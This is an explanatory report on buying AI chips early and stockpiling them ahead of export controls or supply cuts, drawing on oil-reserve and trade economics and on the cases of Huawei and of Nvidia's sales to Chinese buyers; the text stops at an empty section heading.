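# Stockpiling AI chips and reserving computing capacity ahead of supply disruptions

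## What is bought early and why it matters for AI progress

In the months before April 2025, the Chinese internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked the American chip designer Nvidia for about one million H20 chips, roughly a year's supply, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. They expected the US government to restrict sales of the chips, and it did so in April, before Nvidia had delivered all of them.

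Advance buying means buying earlier than one otherwise would because one expects supply to be cut or restricted. Stockpiling is a narrower term for holding more chips or parts than the buyer currently needs, as protection against such a cut. Newspapers tend to call both stockpiling, but a company that buys a year's worth of chips in three months and switches them all on has bought early without building a stockpile.

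Buyers seek chips early because AI progress has depended on them. Developers have made better models largely by training them with more computing power, or "compute". *Trends in AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by running more chips at once, training for longer and moving to better chips as they came out. Without new chips, they can still train for longer, but this delays their models when they are already short of time.

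### What an accelerator is made of, and where

An accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and H20, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The arithmetic happens on the die, a single piece of processed silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supply the die with data fast enough to keep it working. Packaging joins the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the dominant method, CoWoS, which places the die and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections.

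Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design accelerators but pay the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication, Epoch AI estimates, and also does the CoWoS packaging. The work is done at close to the scale of individual atoms, and the designers have preferred to pay for TSMC's skill rather than develop their own. TSMC is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are still in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The memory comes mostly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, and normally has to be packaged at TSMC before AI developers can use it. The exception is Huawei, which accounted for roughly 6% of accelerators in 2025 and builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain because US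 rules restricted its access to TSMC.

Epoch AI estimates that the four big American accelerator designers spent 63% of their component budgets on memory in the last quarter of 2025, 15% on packaging and only 13% on dies. Memory and packaging also have the least spare capacity. The same four designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced die production, the rest of which went into phones, computers and network equipment. An accelerator designer short of dies can therefore outbid a phone maker, but one short of memory has hardly anyone to outbid except other accelerator designers.

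All three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage should last through 2027. Building a large new reserve of HBM would therefore mean making fewer accelerators now. A reserve of only one part is also useless unless its owner can get the other parts.

Because production takes months, chips already being made also give the supply chain a small, unplanned buffer. In Epoch AI's models, TSMC fabricates a die 12 to 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. If only fabrication stopped, finished accelerators would keep shipping for three or four months. If packaging stopped too, as it might in a war over Taiwan, only chips that were already packaged would still ship, and only if someone could get them off the island.

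### The compute stock, deliveries and cover

AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts for about 2.3. Epoch AI puts the H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy US rules, at about 0.15. The million H20s that the Chinese companies wanted therefore equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents. These figures are theoretical, and actual performance varies with the task. The H20 does relatively better at running trained models than at training new ones.

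The compute stock is all the accelerators that a firm, a country or the world has at a given time, and deliveries are the new accelerators added in a period. By the end of 2025, sellers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, about 4 million of them in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these were running, because accelerators take time to install. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation at the end of the year, and if it takes two, about 12 million. These figures are estimates based on revenue, prices and press reports. They leave out retirements, which matter little while the stock grows this fast.

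A blockade or an export control stops deliveries of new chips but doesn't shrink the existing compute stock. Unlike oil or grain, which are consumed when used, an accelerator that went into service last year will keep working for several more years. The disruption instead prevents the stock from growing, which can still be a large loss. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so if deliveries had stopped on the first day of that year, the world would have ended it with a third of the compute it actually had.

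Cover is the number of months a stockpile would last if its owner kept installing chips at the current rate. Suppose a company keeps 120,000 spare accelerators in a warehouse and installs 10,000 new ones every month. If its supplier stops shipping, it has 12 months of cover. After those 12 months, all 120,000 are running, but the company has no more to add.

That calculation assumes the company keeps installing 10,000 chips a month, but companies in this industry all want to install more over time. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that newly sold computing capacity had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so the amount sold each quarter doubles every nine months. A company that matched that growth using only its stockpile would run out in about eight and a half months instead of twelve.

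The October figure replaces Epoch AI's estimate of January 2026, which was 3.3 times a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. Much of the difference probably comes from the years covered. The older trend line took in 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the newer one begins after that surge. Growth may have slowed further since, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant, and buyers may only have been between generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked sales of its new Rubin chips. The revision matters for any estimate of what a cut in supply would cost. Over two years the old rate multiplies quarterly deliveries by almost eleven and the new one by a little over six, so a world without deliveries falls behind more slowly than it seemed to in January. (A nine-month doubling also appears in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*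 (2025), but there it describes the performance of the leading individual machines, not chip sales.)

Part of the growth comes from better chips, not just more of them, so those who buy early get less computing power for their money. Performance per chip has risen by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so a buyer who spends a fixed budget one year too soon gets about a third less computing power. Chips are also useful at the frontier for only a limited time. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

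### Three things called hoarding

People who complain of hoarding in this market may mean parts stored in a warehouse, accelerators bought early and used immediately, or contracts for capacity that does not exist yet. These differ greatly in value when supply stops.

Chinese companies reportedly stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted its sale to China at the end of 2024. Stockpiled parts provide no computing power until they are built into finished chips, but they can keep a production line running for some months if the owner also has processor dies and access to a working packaging plant. They are useful to a country that has its own factories but lacks a particular component. They would be of no use to an AI developer that rents its computers.

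Accelerators bought early and already installed provide their full computing power when supply stops and continue to do so afterward. They are also useful before the disruption, which makes them inexpensive insurance. Since most large AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, one should expect them to install finished accelerators bought in advance rather than store them. There is some sign of this in the H20 case, where the orders coincided with a jump in Chinese demand for computing power after the AI company DeepSeek's rise in early 2025, though an outsider can't easily tell how many of those chips the buyers would have ordered anyway. A buyer that has put every chip into service starts the shortage with more computing power but has no spare chips to add during it.

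Boxed, finished accelerators could in principle be running soon after a supply cut. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. But the chips would need powered data centre space. Each draws around 1,000 watts, and cooling and other overheads roughly double that, so a million would need about two gigawatts. Data centres of gigawatt size take about two years to build, so the space would have to be built in advance and kept empty. A company seems unlikely to pay for both idle chips and an idle building while its competitors use theirs.

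A capacity contract gives a customer a claim on future chips, memory or rented computing power. If the hardware has not been built when supply stops, the contract provides no immediate capacity and only sets the customer's place in the queue. Contracts may still help before then, because firm orders persuade suppliers to expand. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, for example. But a new line in South Korea adds to supply only while the country can export and someone can package the chips.

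Contracts to rent machines that are already running differ from contracts for future capacity, though a developer may announce both in the same press release. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so chips stay in its fleet for several years once they are installed. Those chips would keep running if supply were cut. An announcement of "secured" gigawatts is therefore more useful if it states how many are already running.

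### How an export control takes effect

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of a product to certain buyers or requires a licence for it. The rule can take effect on the day it is announced or some weeks later. If it requires a licence, the seller must then obtain one before shipping, and officials may grant the application, refuse it or leave it undecided. A licence requirement is formally milder than a ban, but it has the same effect on the customer until a licence is granted.

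The US restriction on exporting Nvidia's H20 chip to China looked permanent in April 2025 but softened within about three months. Nvidia revealed that April that it could no longer export the chip to Chinese customers (Lim, 2025, *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*). By July the US had lifted the ban (Fortune, 2025), but at the end of that month Nvidia still needed licences to ship (Evertiq, 2025). A buyer preparing for an export control therefore has to guess how long it will last as well as when it will start, and may end up with a warehouse of ageing chips after the market has reopened.

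Controls of this type restrict shipments. They do not apply to accelerators already in the country, and Chinese customers may generally rent computing power abroad, subject to use restrictions and sanctions-list checks, as Epoch AI points out. Chips that arrive before the effective date are therefore unaffected by the controls, which is why the time between the first credible rumour and that date matters so much. "After all, it wasn't banned at the time," a Chinese technology executive said of the H20 purchases, KrASIA reported.

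How much a buyer can do with the warning depends on the production times given above. With four months or more, there is still time to make extra dies and turn them into finished chips. With less, buyers are mostly competing for what the seller already has in stock or in process, so any extra chips one company gets leave fewer for the others. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began to prepare in 2024, well before the rule. The US had restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, so a third round was fairly easy to foresee. A government that wants to avoid a rush of orders would have to announce late and enforce at once, which leaves its own exporters with goods they can no longer sell. Nvidia's $5.5 billion charge gives an idea of how much that can cost them.

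### Whose progress

A purchase that is trivial relative to the global stock of chips can still be important for the buyer. The 150,000 H100-equivalents in the Chinese request were under 1% of the global stock at the end of 2025, but about a seventh of what Chinese companies owned. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that those companies held just over 5% of the global stock at the time, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. A later count in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts China's share of the compute sold since 2022 at about 10%, including its own production, and the US share at 72%.

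Even without a stockpile, the leading American developers have some protection against a supply disruption. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15 to 20% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. If deliveries stopped everywhere, they could keep growing for a while by outbidding other users for rented machines, which would preserve their progress but leave those users with less compute.

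If new chips stopped arriving, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability (AI timelines) would have to move later. Chips bought beforehand would offset some of the delay. How many months of AI progress does advance buying preserve, and for whom?

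## Buying ahead of an embargo: what economists had worked out before AI chips

Most of the theory of buying ahead of a supply cut comes from work on oil. After the OPEC embargo of the 1970s, the US Congress set a target of one billion barrels for a national reserve, and economists studied how much the government should buy, when, and for whose benefit. Their answers depend on features of oil that AI chips mostly lack: oil keeps for years in salt caverns, earns nothing while stored, and can be burned only once.

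### A reserve as a weapon against a cartel

*Stockpiling Strategies and Cartel Prices* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1977) studies how a government can use a reserve to influence a cartel's future prices, rather than as insurance against bad luck, the more obvious reason to hold one. In the model, the cartel charges the price that earns it the most, and the government's stockpile changes what that price will be later. The paper treats an embargo as the extreme case, "in effect an infinite import price".

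The simplest version of the model has two periods. Consumers buy K − ap units in each, where p is the price, K is the amount they would take if the oil were free, and a measures how quickly they cut back as the price rises. In the first period the cartel sets a price, p₁, and the government of the consuming country buys S units on top of what its citizens use. In the second period the cartel sets a new price and the government sells its S units at home. This leaves less demand for the cartel to serve, so its most profitable price falls from K/2a to (K − S)/2a. The government therefore stores oil until p₁ equals the discounted benefit of one more stored unit, which gives S = K − 4ap₁/3β, where β is what a dollar in the second period is worth in the first. The cartel anticipates this when it sets p₁.

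Suppose consumers would use 100 units of oil if it were free, and one unit less for each dollar added to the price, and that both sides face an interest rate of 5%. Without a reserve, the cartel charges $50 in both periods. With a reserve, it charges about $51.70 in the first period, the government stores 27.6 units, and the cartel then charges about $36.20 in the second. The government loses about $15.50 on every unit it stored. Its citizens gain more than the government loses, because oil is cheaper in the second period, and their net benefit over the two periods rises by 7.7%. The cartel also gains, by 6.0%, because it sells much more in the first period.

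No private company would make such a trade, buying high and selling low so that other people can buy cheaply. This is Nichols and Zeckhauser's main argument for a government reserve. But a lower world price helps all importers, including those that stored nothing, so each country has less reason to store. Two equal countries that decide separately hold less than 60% of what one united country would. If some importers form a stockpiling alliance, those outside it gain proportionately more than its members.

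Little of this carries over directly to accelerators. The cartel in the model will sell any quantity at the price it has named, but accelerator makers can't, because they can't get enough memory. Oil storage was also very cheap. Official estimates at the time were about a dollar a barrel to build the space and a cent a barrel per year to run it. When Nichols and Zeckhauser added rough production and storage costs to a ten-period version of the model, the consuming country's gain fell only from 23.0% to 22.7%. And a government that imposes an export control deliberately gives up some of its exporters' revenue, whereas the cartel tries to maximise its own.

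As in the oil model, a reserve of chips may affect whether a government cuts off supply at all. An export control is less attractive if the rival's reserve would protect it from harm for two years. But a government that sees a rival stockpiling has a reason to act quickly. The oil model can't show which effect is larger, because the cartel in it is motivated only by money.

### A reserve against a random disruption

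*A Dynamic Programming Model of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Teisberg 1981) treats the state of the oil market as partly random. The model works backwards in time, finding the purchase or sale with the lowest expected cost for each combination of reserve size and market condition. It takes into account the position each choice would leave the government in a year later. The result is a rule for how much to buy or sell in each situation, rather than a single target such as a billion barrels.

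*Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, a small model that cites Teisberg's article and comes with the GAMS optimisation software, shows how stockpiling affects prices. In the model, the world produces 110 units of oil a year. After a normal year there is a 20% chance of a disrupted one, which removes 11 units, and after a disrupted year the chance of another is 50%. Demand hardly responds to price, so under the model's price equation, losing a tenth of supply raises the price from about $34.50 a barrel to about $55. If the government releases 3 units from the reserve that year, the price is about $48.50. But if it buys 3 units in a normal year, the price rises to about $39 for every buyer.

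Each unit added to the reserve does less good than the one before, and filling the reserve quickly is expensive. A government that buys slowly pays less per barrel but runs a greater risk that a disruption will come before the reserve is full. The GAMS model also rules out adding to the reserve in a disrupted year, when panic buying would do the most damage.

Private companies follow no such rule. *Inventory Optimization in the U.S. Petroleum Industry* notes that, in two of the three oil shocks before its publication, observers blamed much of the rapid price rise on companies that built up inventories hoping for speculative profit. The government's reserve was a small fraction of American oil inventories, so its effect depended on whether private holders released oil at the same time or bought what the government sold.

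Hillman and Long (1983), in *Pricing and Depletion of an Exhaustible Resource*, studied a country that both imports oil and pumps its own. If imports may stop, the country as a whole does best to pump more slowly and leave more in the ground. Competitive companies do this without being told to, because they expect a high price after the cutoff and want to have oil to sell then. Companies that expect to dominate the home market after the cutoff pump too much beforehand, probably because they would hold back output later to keep the price up and so have less use for a large stock. Similarly, if only one or two firms in a country could turn stored memory into accelerators after a cutoff, they might store less of it than the country would want.

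### The storage rule, applied to an accelerator

In its shortest form, the rule for a stockpiler is to buy another unit as long as the probability of a cut, multiplied by the price during the cut, exceeds today's price plus the cost of holding the unit. Taken literally, this would stop anyone from ever storing oil. In the model above, 20% of $55 is $11, and a barrel costs nearly $35. The short form leaves out the other 80%, in which no disruption comes and the barrel is still worth about what its owner paid. A fuller version is:

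q × (price after a cut) + (1 − q) × (price if supply continues) > price today + holding cost

where q is the probability of a cut before the buyer would otherwise have bought, and the holding cost is interest plus storage. For the barrel, the left side is about $38.70. Even after discounting at the model's 5% and paying 32 cents for storage, the owner comes out ahead by nearly $2. The rule also tells the buyer when to stop. As reserves grow, everyone expects a lower price during a disruption, and at some point the next barrel no longer pays for itself.

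The short form is correct for a good that becomes worthless if no cut comes. Accelerators fall between that and oil. In a made-up example, an accelerator costs $30,000, interest and storage come to $3,000 a year, the chance of a cut-off within the year is 20%, and a cut-off at the end of the year would double the price to $60,000. If supply continues, the same performance will cost about $20,000 in a year's time, based on the 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured, though resale prices can fall less than this when chips are scarce.

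| | Worth in a year, no cut | Worth in a year, after a cut | Average at a 20% chance | Chance needed to cover $33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good that doesn't age, in storage | $30,000 | $60,000 | $36,000 | 10% |
| Accelerator in storage | $20,000 | $60,000 | $28,000 | 32.5% |
| Accelerator in service, earning $10,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $38,000 | 7.5% |

At a 20% risk of a cut-off, it makes sense to store the good that doesn't age, but storing an accelerator loses $5,000 on average. The buyer pays $33,000 for something that will probably be worth $20,000, a premium of $13,000 for one year's insurance. To justify that, the buyer has to put the chance of a cut-off at about one in three or expect a much worse shortage. If the price tripled after a cut-off, a 19% chance would be enough.

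The answer changes if the buyer puts the accelerator to work. The third row assumes that it earns $10,000 a year after electricity, space and upkeep, which nearly covers the premium. A buyer who sees no risk would still wait for next year's cheaper chip, but a 7.5% risk is enough to make buying now the better choice. If the accelerator earned more than $13,000 a year, the buyer would buy now whatever the risk, and the purchase would be an ordinary investment that also provides protection. The oil papers have no equivalent case because a barrel earns nothing in storage.

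A company that stores AI chips unused gives up the income they could generate, so storing them makes sense only if the company is fairly sure that supply will be cut or can't get the power to run them.

How well a stockpile holds its value also depends on the type of supply cut. An accelerator loses value mainly because better ones arrive. If a war stopped production for everybody, no better chips would arrive, and an old accelerator would keep its rank. An export control aimed at one country would leave the rest of the world free to upgrade, so that country's stored chips would be valuable at home but fall further behind those of foreign competitors each year.

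Few buyers in this market plan to resell, so for most of them the "price after a cut" is what an extra accelerator would be worth in their own data centres when they can't get another one. A company that does hope to profit from a shortage has to consider that the government may not let it. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that private speculators store too little partly because they expect price controls or special taxes during the shortages that would otherwise bring them large profits.

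Finally, the result depends heavily on how long the buyer has to wait. The calculation so far assumes the buyer holds the accelerator for a year. If a government will instead announce its decision next month, ageing and holding costs come to only about $1,230 on a $30,000 accelerator, and the owner gains nearly $30,000 if supply is cut. A chance of about 4% is then enough to justify buying, even if the chip sits unused. Buyers who ignore a vague threat for years may therefore be acting rationally when they rush to buy in the last few weeks before a decision.

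### What importers did before tariff votes

Before China joined the World Trade Organization, the US had to decide every year whether to renew the status that gave Chinese goods its normal low tariffs. If it had refused, tariffs would have jumped. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) uses monthly trade data to examine what American importers did before and after each renewal vote.

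Imports rose before the vote and fell after renewal. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, so imports of a good whose tariff could have risen by 30 percentage points would have swung by nearly 19%. Importers bought early even though, by Alessandria and colleagues' estimate, they saw only about a 3.2% chance each year that renewal would be refused.

The storage rule explains why importers responded so strongly to such a small risk. A 3.2% chance of a 30-point tariff is worth about 1% of the price of the goods. At the 10% yearly holding cost used in the example above, keeping ordinary goods for an extra month costs about 0.8%. Ordering a month early therefore slightly more than covers its cost, but ordering a year early would cost far more than it saved. Alessandria and colleagues show that an inventory model produces the same pattern. In the model, importers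 let their stock run down to a lower limit and then order enough to reach an upper one. A tariff threat makes them reorder sooner, so after the vote they have plenty of stock and order little. As expected, the effect was stronger for goods that are easier to store.

They also found that the expected rise in tariffs drove all of the early buying, while uncertainty in itself reduced it, presumably because an importer that doesn't know what will happen also has a reason to wait.

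The design is convincing because China kept its status each year, so a higher tariff can't explain why imports dropped after the vote. The effect of early buying is harder to isolate for the 2025 US tariffs. Importers rushed goods into the country early that year, before President Trump announced broad tariffs on 2 April, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis recorded a fall of about 16% in total imports from March to April. That fall reflected both the early buying and the tariffs themselves, which would have reduced imports anyway.

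The same difficulty affects any estimate of how many accelerators Chinese companies bought early. The natural measure of advance buying is the dip that follows it. If orders fall below their old level after a surge, buyers had moved purchases forward, but if orders stay high, buyers just needed more. The H20 restriction of April 2025 stopped shipments, so no such dip could be observed. The tariff studies also concern price increases, after which importers could still get the goods by paying more. A ban removes that option, which should make buyers willing to buy early in response to even smaller risks. But Chinese factories could presumably make more shoes and toys when importers ordered early, whereas accelerator makers have much less room to increase output.

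### Orders in a shortage

When a manufacturer can't fill all its orders, it divides what it has in proportion to what each customer ordered. The customers know this, so each orders more than it needs, and the orders become an unreliable measure of demand. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang called this the rationing game in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997).

Suppose a manufacturer has 100 accelerators, which it divides in proportion to orders, and two customers that need 80 each. If both order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 160 while the other still orders 80, the first gets about 67 and the second 33. If the second customer then also orders 160, both are back to 50, but the manufacturer's order book shows demand for 320 accelerators when the real need is 160.

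Nothing in this example prevents the next round of orders from going even higher. In the model developed by Lee and his colleagues, customers hold back because they don't know how much the manufacturer will produce. If it produces a lot, they receive everything they ordered and have to keep it. Orders should therefore be most inflated where customers can cancel cheaply, and much less inflated where they must pay in advance.

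ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly asked for a million H20s when they had reason to doubt that they would get them all, so the figure may overstate what they needed. In a rationed market, a request is only an upper limit on need. A memory maker deciding whether to build a new plant has the same problem interpreting its orders, and a mistake there costs billions.

Real purchases do more harm than inflated orders, which exist only on paper and disappear when the shortage ends. Klumpp and Su (2024), in *Stockpiling and Shortages*, examine the toilet-paper shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic, when people emptied the shelves by buying extra because they expected to find them empty. They find that when supply falls short and prices can't adjust, the same market can end up with different amounts of stockpiling, and the severity of the shortage depends partly on how severe people expect it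 to be. An accelerator market in which sellers allocate chips to favoured customers instead of raising prices meets those conditions fairly well. However, most buyers will install the accelerators they get, so a chip that one developer bought at another's expense still does useful computing, whereas a shopper's surplus toilet paper helps nobody.

### One buyer and all buyers

An individual company can get more accelerators even when factories are full by taking chips that would have gone to someone else. The Chinese request for H20s, at about 150,000 H100-equivalents, was less than 4% of what sellers delivered worldwide in the last quarter of 2025. A buyer of that size can get its chips by paying more, ordering sooner or promising future orders. Other customers then get slightly fewer chips or wait slightly longer.

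Teisberg concluded that the effectiveness of an oil stockpile depends heavily on how supply responds. For AI chips, it depends almost entirely on this. If factories respond to early orders by producing more, the world gains additional chips. If they can't, early orders only determine which buyers get the existing output, and buyers as a group end up with no more chips than they would have had otherwise.

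Suppose all buyers agreed to build up, within a year, a reserve of finished accelerators equal to three months of deliveries. Either factories would have to make a quarter more than planned, or a quarter of the year's output would have to go into warehouses. With high-bandwidth memory sold out, factories couldn't make the extra chips, so the reserve would have to come from planned output. The world would then have less computing power in use throughout that year. If supply then stopped, the owners would install the reserve and have the same compute stock as if they had installed every chip on arrival. They would have given up months of computing and gained only a smoother path to the same total, plus perhaps some unworn replacements for machines that fail.

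A reserve of oil does add to later supply, because somebody would otherwise have burned the stored barrels already.

Chip buyers also have the opposite incentives from the importers in the oil papers. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's analysis, importers store too little oil because most of the benefit goes to others. An accelerator benefits mainly its owner, and when output is fixed, part of the burden of early buying falls on the customers who go without. Each company therefore has good reason to buy early even when the industry as a whole gains nothing.

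Like a single buyer, a country that expects an export control can get chips it would otherwise have gone without by importing them before the control takes effect, which leaves fewer for foreign customers. If production at TSMC were cut, there would be no outside supply to draw on. Early orders would then help everyone only if they were placed far enough ahead for suppliers to add memory, packaging and fabrication capacity and have it running before the cut.

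## 2019 to 2023: Huawei's processors and the first Nvidia orders

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, was the first company to build a large stockpile of advanced chips to guard against US export controls. The chips were for phones and base stations, not AI, but the case is useful because Huawei publishes its accounts and the stockpile has since run out.

On 16 May 2019 the US put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send it goods covered by US export rules. Huawei had by then been stockpiling American components for almost a year, according to the research firms Haitong and Canalys, whose findings Communications Today reported.

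The listing hurt Huawei less than one might expect. Revenue from its consumer business, which includes phones, rose 34% in 2019, according to its *Annual Report 2019*. Huawei's HiSilicon division designed its most important chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. The US did not bring such foreign-made chips under its rules until a year later, so for these chips the 2019 listing served mainly as a warning.

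In late 2019 TSMC began making many more of Huawei's Tiangang chips, the most important part of a 5G base station. It shipped over two million before the cut-off, according to a Bloomberg story carried by the South African news site TechCentral. At one point the orders were so large that TSMC's executives wondered whether they had underestimated global demand. A manufacturer can misjudge demand from such orders even when the customer wants every chip, as Huawei did. Huawei also placed a $700 million order with TSMC just before the US announced its next rule, according to Asia Economy's *Semiconductors, Huawei's 'Brief Boom' Special*.

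### Four months to finish, no time to start

On 15 May 2020 the US announced that chipmakers anywhere in the world would need a licence to supply Huawei if they used American technology at any stage of production, as TSMC did. The US suspended the rule for its first 120 days, and Fortune (2020) reported that TSMC would still complete orders placed before 15 May and due before September.

The exemption covered only items already in production on 15 May and some shipments in transit, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020). In July, TSMC confirmed that it had accepted no new Huawei orders since 15 May, according to *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020). Huawei therefore had four months to receive chips but could not order more.

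Epoch AI estimates that accelerators take 12 to 16 weeks to make. If phone processors take about as long, 120 days was enough for TSMC to finish nearly all the chips it had started. Only chips already started qualified. At most part of the $700 million order would have met that condition, because a factory can't start that many chips in a few days.

On 17 August, with four weeks of the suspension left, the US tightened the rule again. Until then, Huawei could still hope to replace its own processors with standard ones from other companies. The revision blocked the sale of those chips too, so any plan that relied on substitutes failed before Huawei had used up its stockpile. Bloomberg's sources said the change finally crippled Huawei's phone business.

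### What Huawei's accounts show

Huawei's *Annual Report 2020* and Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* record what it held at the end of each year, in billions of yuan:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 58.5 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Finished goods | 52.2 | 34.4 | 30.6 |
| All inventories | 165.4 | 167.3 | 161.1 |
| Advance payments to suppliers | 2.9 | 8.8 | 25.4 |
| Inventory written down during the year | 3.8 | 11.3 | 1.4 |

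The stockpile shows up in raw materials, which include parts waiting to go into products. These rose by half in 2020, or about $4.7 billion, while finished goods fell by a third and total inventories rose by only 1%.

Even this larger stockpile was small compared with Huawei's sales. At the end of 2020 its raw materials were worth 2.3 months of that year's cost of goods sold, up from 1.5 months a year earlier. By the end of 2021 the figure had reached 4.4 months, although Huawei had hardly added to the stockpile. Its revenue had fallen 28.6%, mainly because of the consumer business, so the same parts would last longer.

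Some of the parts turned out to be useless. Huawei wrote down CNY11.3 billion of inventory in 2020, three times as much as the year before, saying that the US rules might prevent it from using certain materials and half-finished goods. It set aside another CNY11.2 billion, mostly for losses on orders it could not cancel, for parts it might not be able to use. Together, the two charges equalled 31% of its operating profit that year. The rules may not account for all of the write-down, but the accounts illustrate the problem with storing parts. If a phone maker runs out of processors, it cannot use its spare cameras and screens.

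### How long the phone processors lasted

The accounts don't separate phone processors from other materials, but market data show when they ran out. The research firm Counterpoint tracks each designer's share of the processors in the world's smartphones. HiSilicon's share peaked at 16% in the second quarter of 2020 and was 3% a year later, according to Asia Times. It was 0.4% in the second quarter of 2022 and zero in the third, as Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei has ran out of chips for smartphones as US sanction crippled* reported. (Asia Times gives 1% instead of 0.4%.)

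Huawei's last processors lasted about two years after TSMC's shipments ended in mid-September 2020, but most of the business had gone within nine months. Huawei had enough processors for roughly five months at its earlier rate of use, and made them last two years by selling far fewer phones. This estimate assumes that Huawei's share fell in a straight line between the quarters with known figures and that the whole phone market stayed about the same size.

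In March 2021, Neil Shah of Counterpoint estimated that Huawei would run out of its own processors that quarter or the next, though its sale of the Honor phone brand might stretch the supply a little (Fortune, 2021). Ken Hu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, seemed to contradict this on 31 March when he said that "we have sufficiently stockpiled semiconductor chips for two years", according to Cha, in *Event on the 31st*. Shah was wrong about when Huawei would use its last chip, but right about when it would stop being a major user of its own processors. Hu's words, at least in translation, could mean either that the chips would last two years or that Huawei had spent two years collecting them. If he meant the first, that was true of phones only if Huawei sold a small fraction of its usual number.

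A two-year supply was more plausible for base stations. Huawei told Chinese network operators that its parts would support construction through 2021 and beyond, according to the Bloomberg story. Those operators had built 690,000 5G base stations in about a year, and Huawei was winning over half of their orders. Two million chips would last a long time in a market of that size. But Huawei shipped 240 million phones in 2019, its consumer chief Richard Yu told an industry event (Fortune, 2020), so two million phone processors would have lasted three days.

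Huawei had enough of the main chip for its base stations but ran short of less important components, and the local replacements used more electricity. Huawei promised to pay part of the operators' extra power bills.

Huawei's phone business survived with the help of processors from the American company Qualcomm. The US let Huawei buy them for its 2021 and 2022 flagship phones, but only in versions that didn't work with 5G, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei is reportedly all out of its homegrown chips but a new*. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor only a few years behind TSMC's best. The stockpile had therefore covered two of the three years between the cut-off and a replacement, though it barely covered the second.

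### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading accelerators. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it designed to stay within the limits, mainly by slowing the connections between chips. This made it harder to train one model on many chips at once, but each chip could still do nearly as much arithmetic as the one it replaced. By the 8-bit measure, an H800 counts as about one H100-equivalent.

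Chinese companies could therefore go on buying chips almost as good as those the US had restricted, but only until the US changed the limits. Huawei had been in a similar position in 2019, when it could still get chips from TSMC, though the rules were expected to cover them eventually. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had placed orders worth over $5 billion for delivery in 2024. The story didn't give the number of chips, but if they were all H800s at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the orders were for about 170,000 chips, with slightly more total computing power than the million H20s that Chinese companies wanted in 2025.

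It is unclear how much of this was advance buying, because the orders came during the worldwide rush for accelerators that followed ChatGPT. Companies with no fear of export controls were also ordering as many as they could.

In mid-October 2023 the US extended its restrictions to the A800 and H800, effective 17 November. Nvidia had already filled its 2023 orders from China and tried to deliver some of the chips due in 2024 during the 30 days before the rules took effect. But on 24 October it disclosed that the US had told it the rules applied immediately. The rules covered the A100, A800, H100 and H800, as well as the L40S, a less powerful data-centre chip.

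Most of the chips would probably have missed the deadline even without the loss of three weeks. Spread evenly over 2024, $5 billion of deliveries comes to about $420 million a month. Even at three times that rate, Nvidia would have delivered only a quarter of the orders in 30 days, and about 6% in one week. The early start therefore kept the buyers from receiving perhaps a fifth of what they had ordered, while three quarters was due too late to arrive in either case. The buyers could have avoided this only by ordering months earlier, for delivery in 2023.

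The cancellations did little harm to Nvidia. A spokesperson told Lim that the controls would have no meaningful effect in the near term because demand was high and the company was allocating its chips to customers in the US and elsewhere. The total number of accelerators in the world probably changed little, but the Chinese companies' competitors got more of them.

### What Tencent and Baidu told investors

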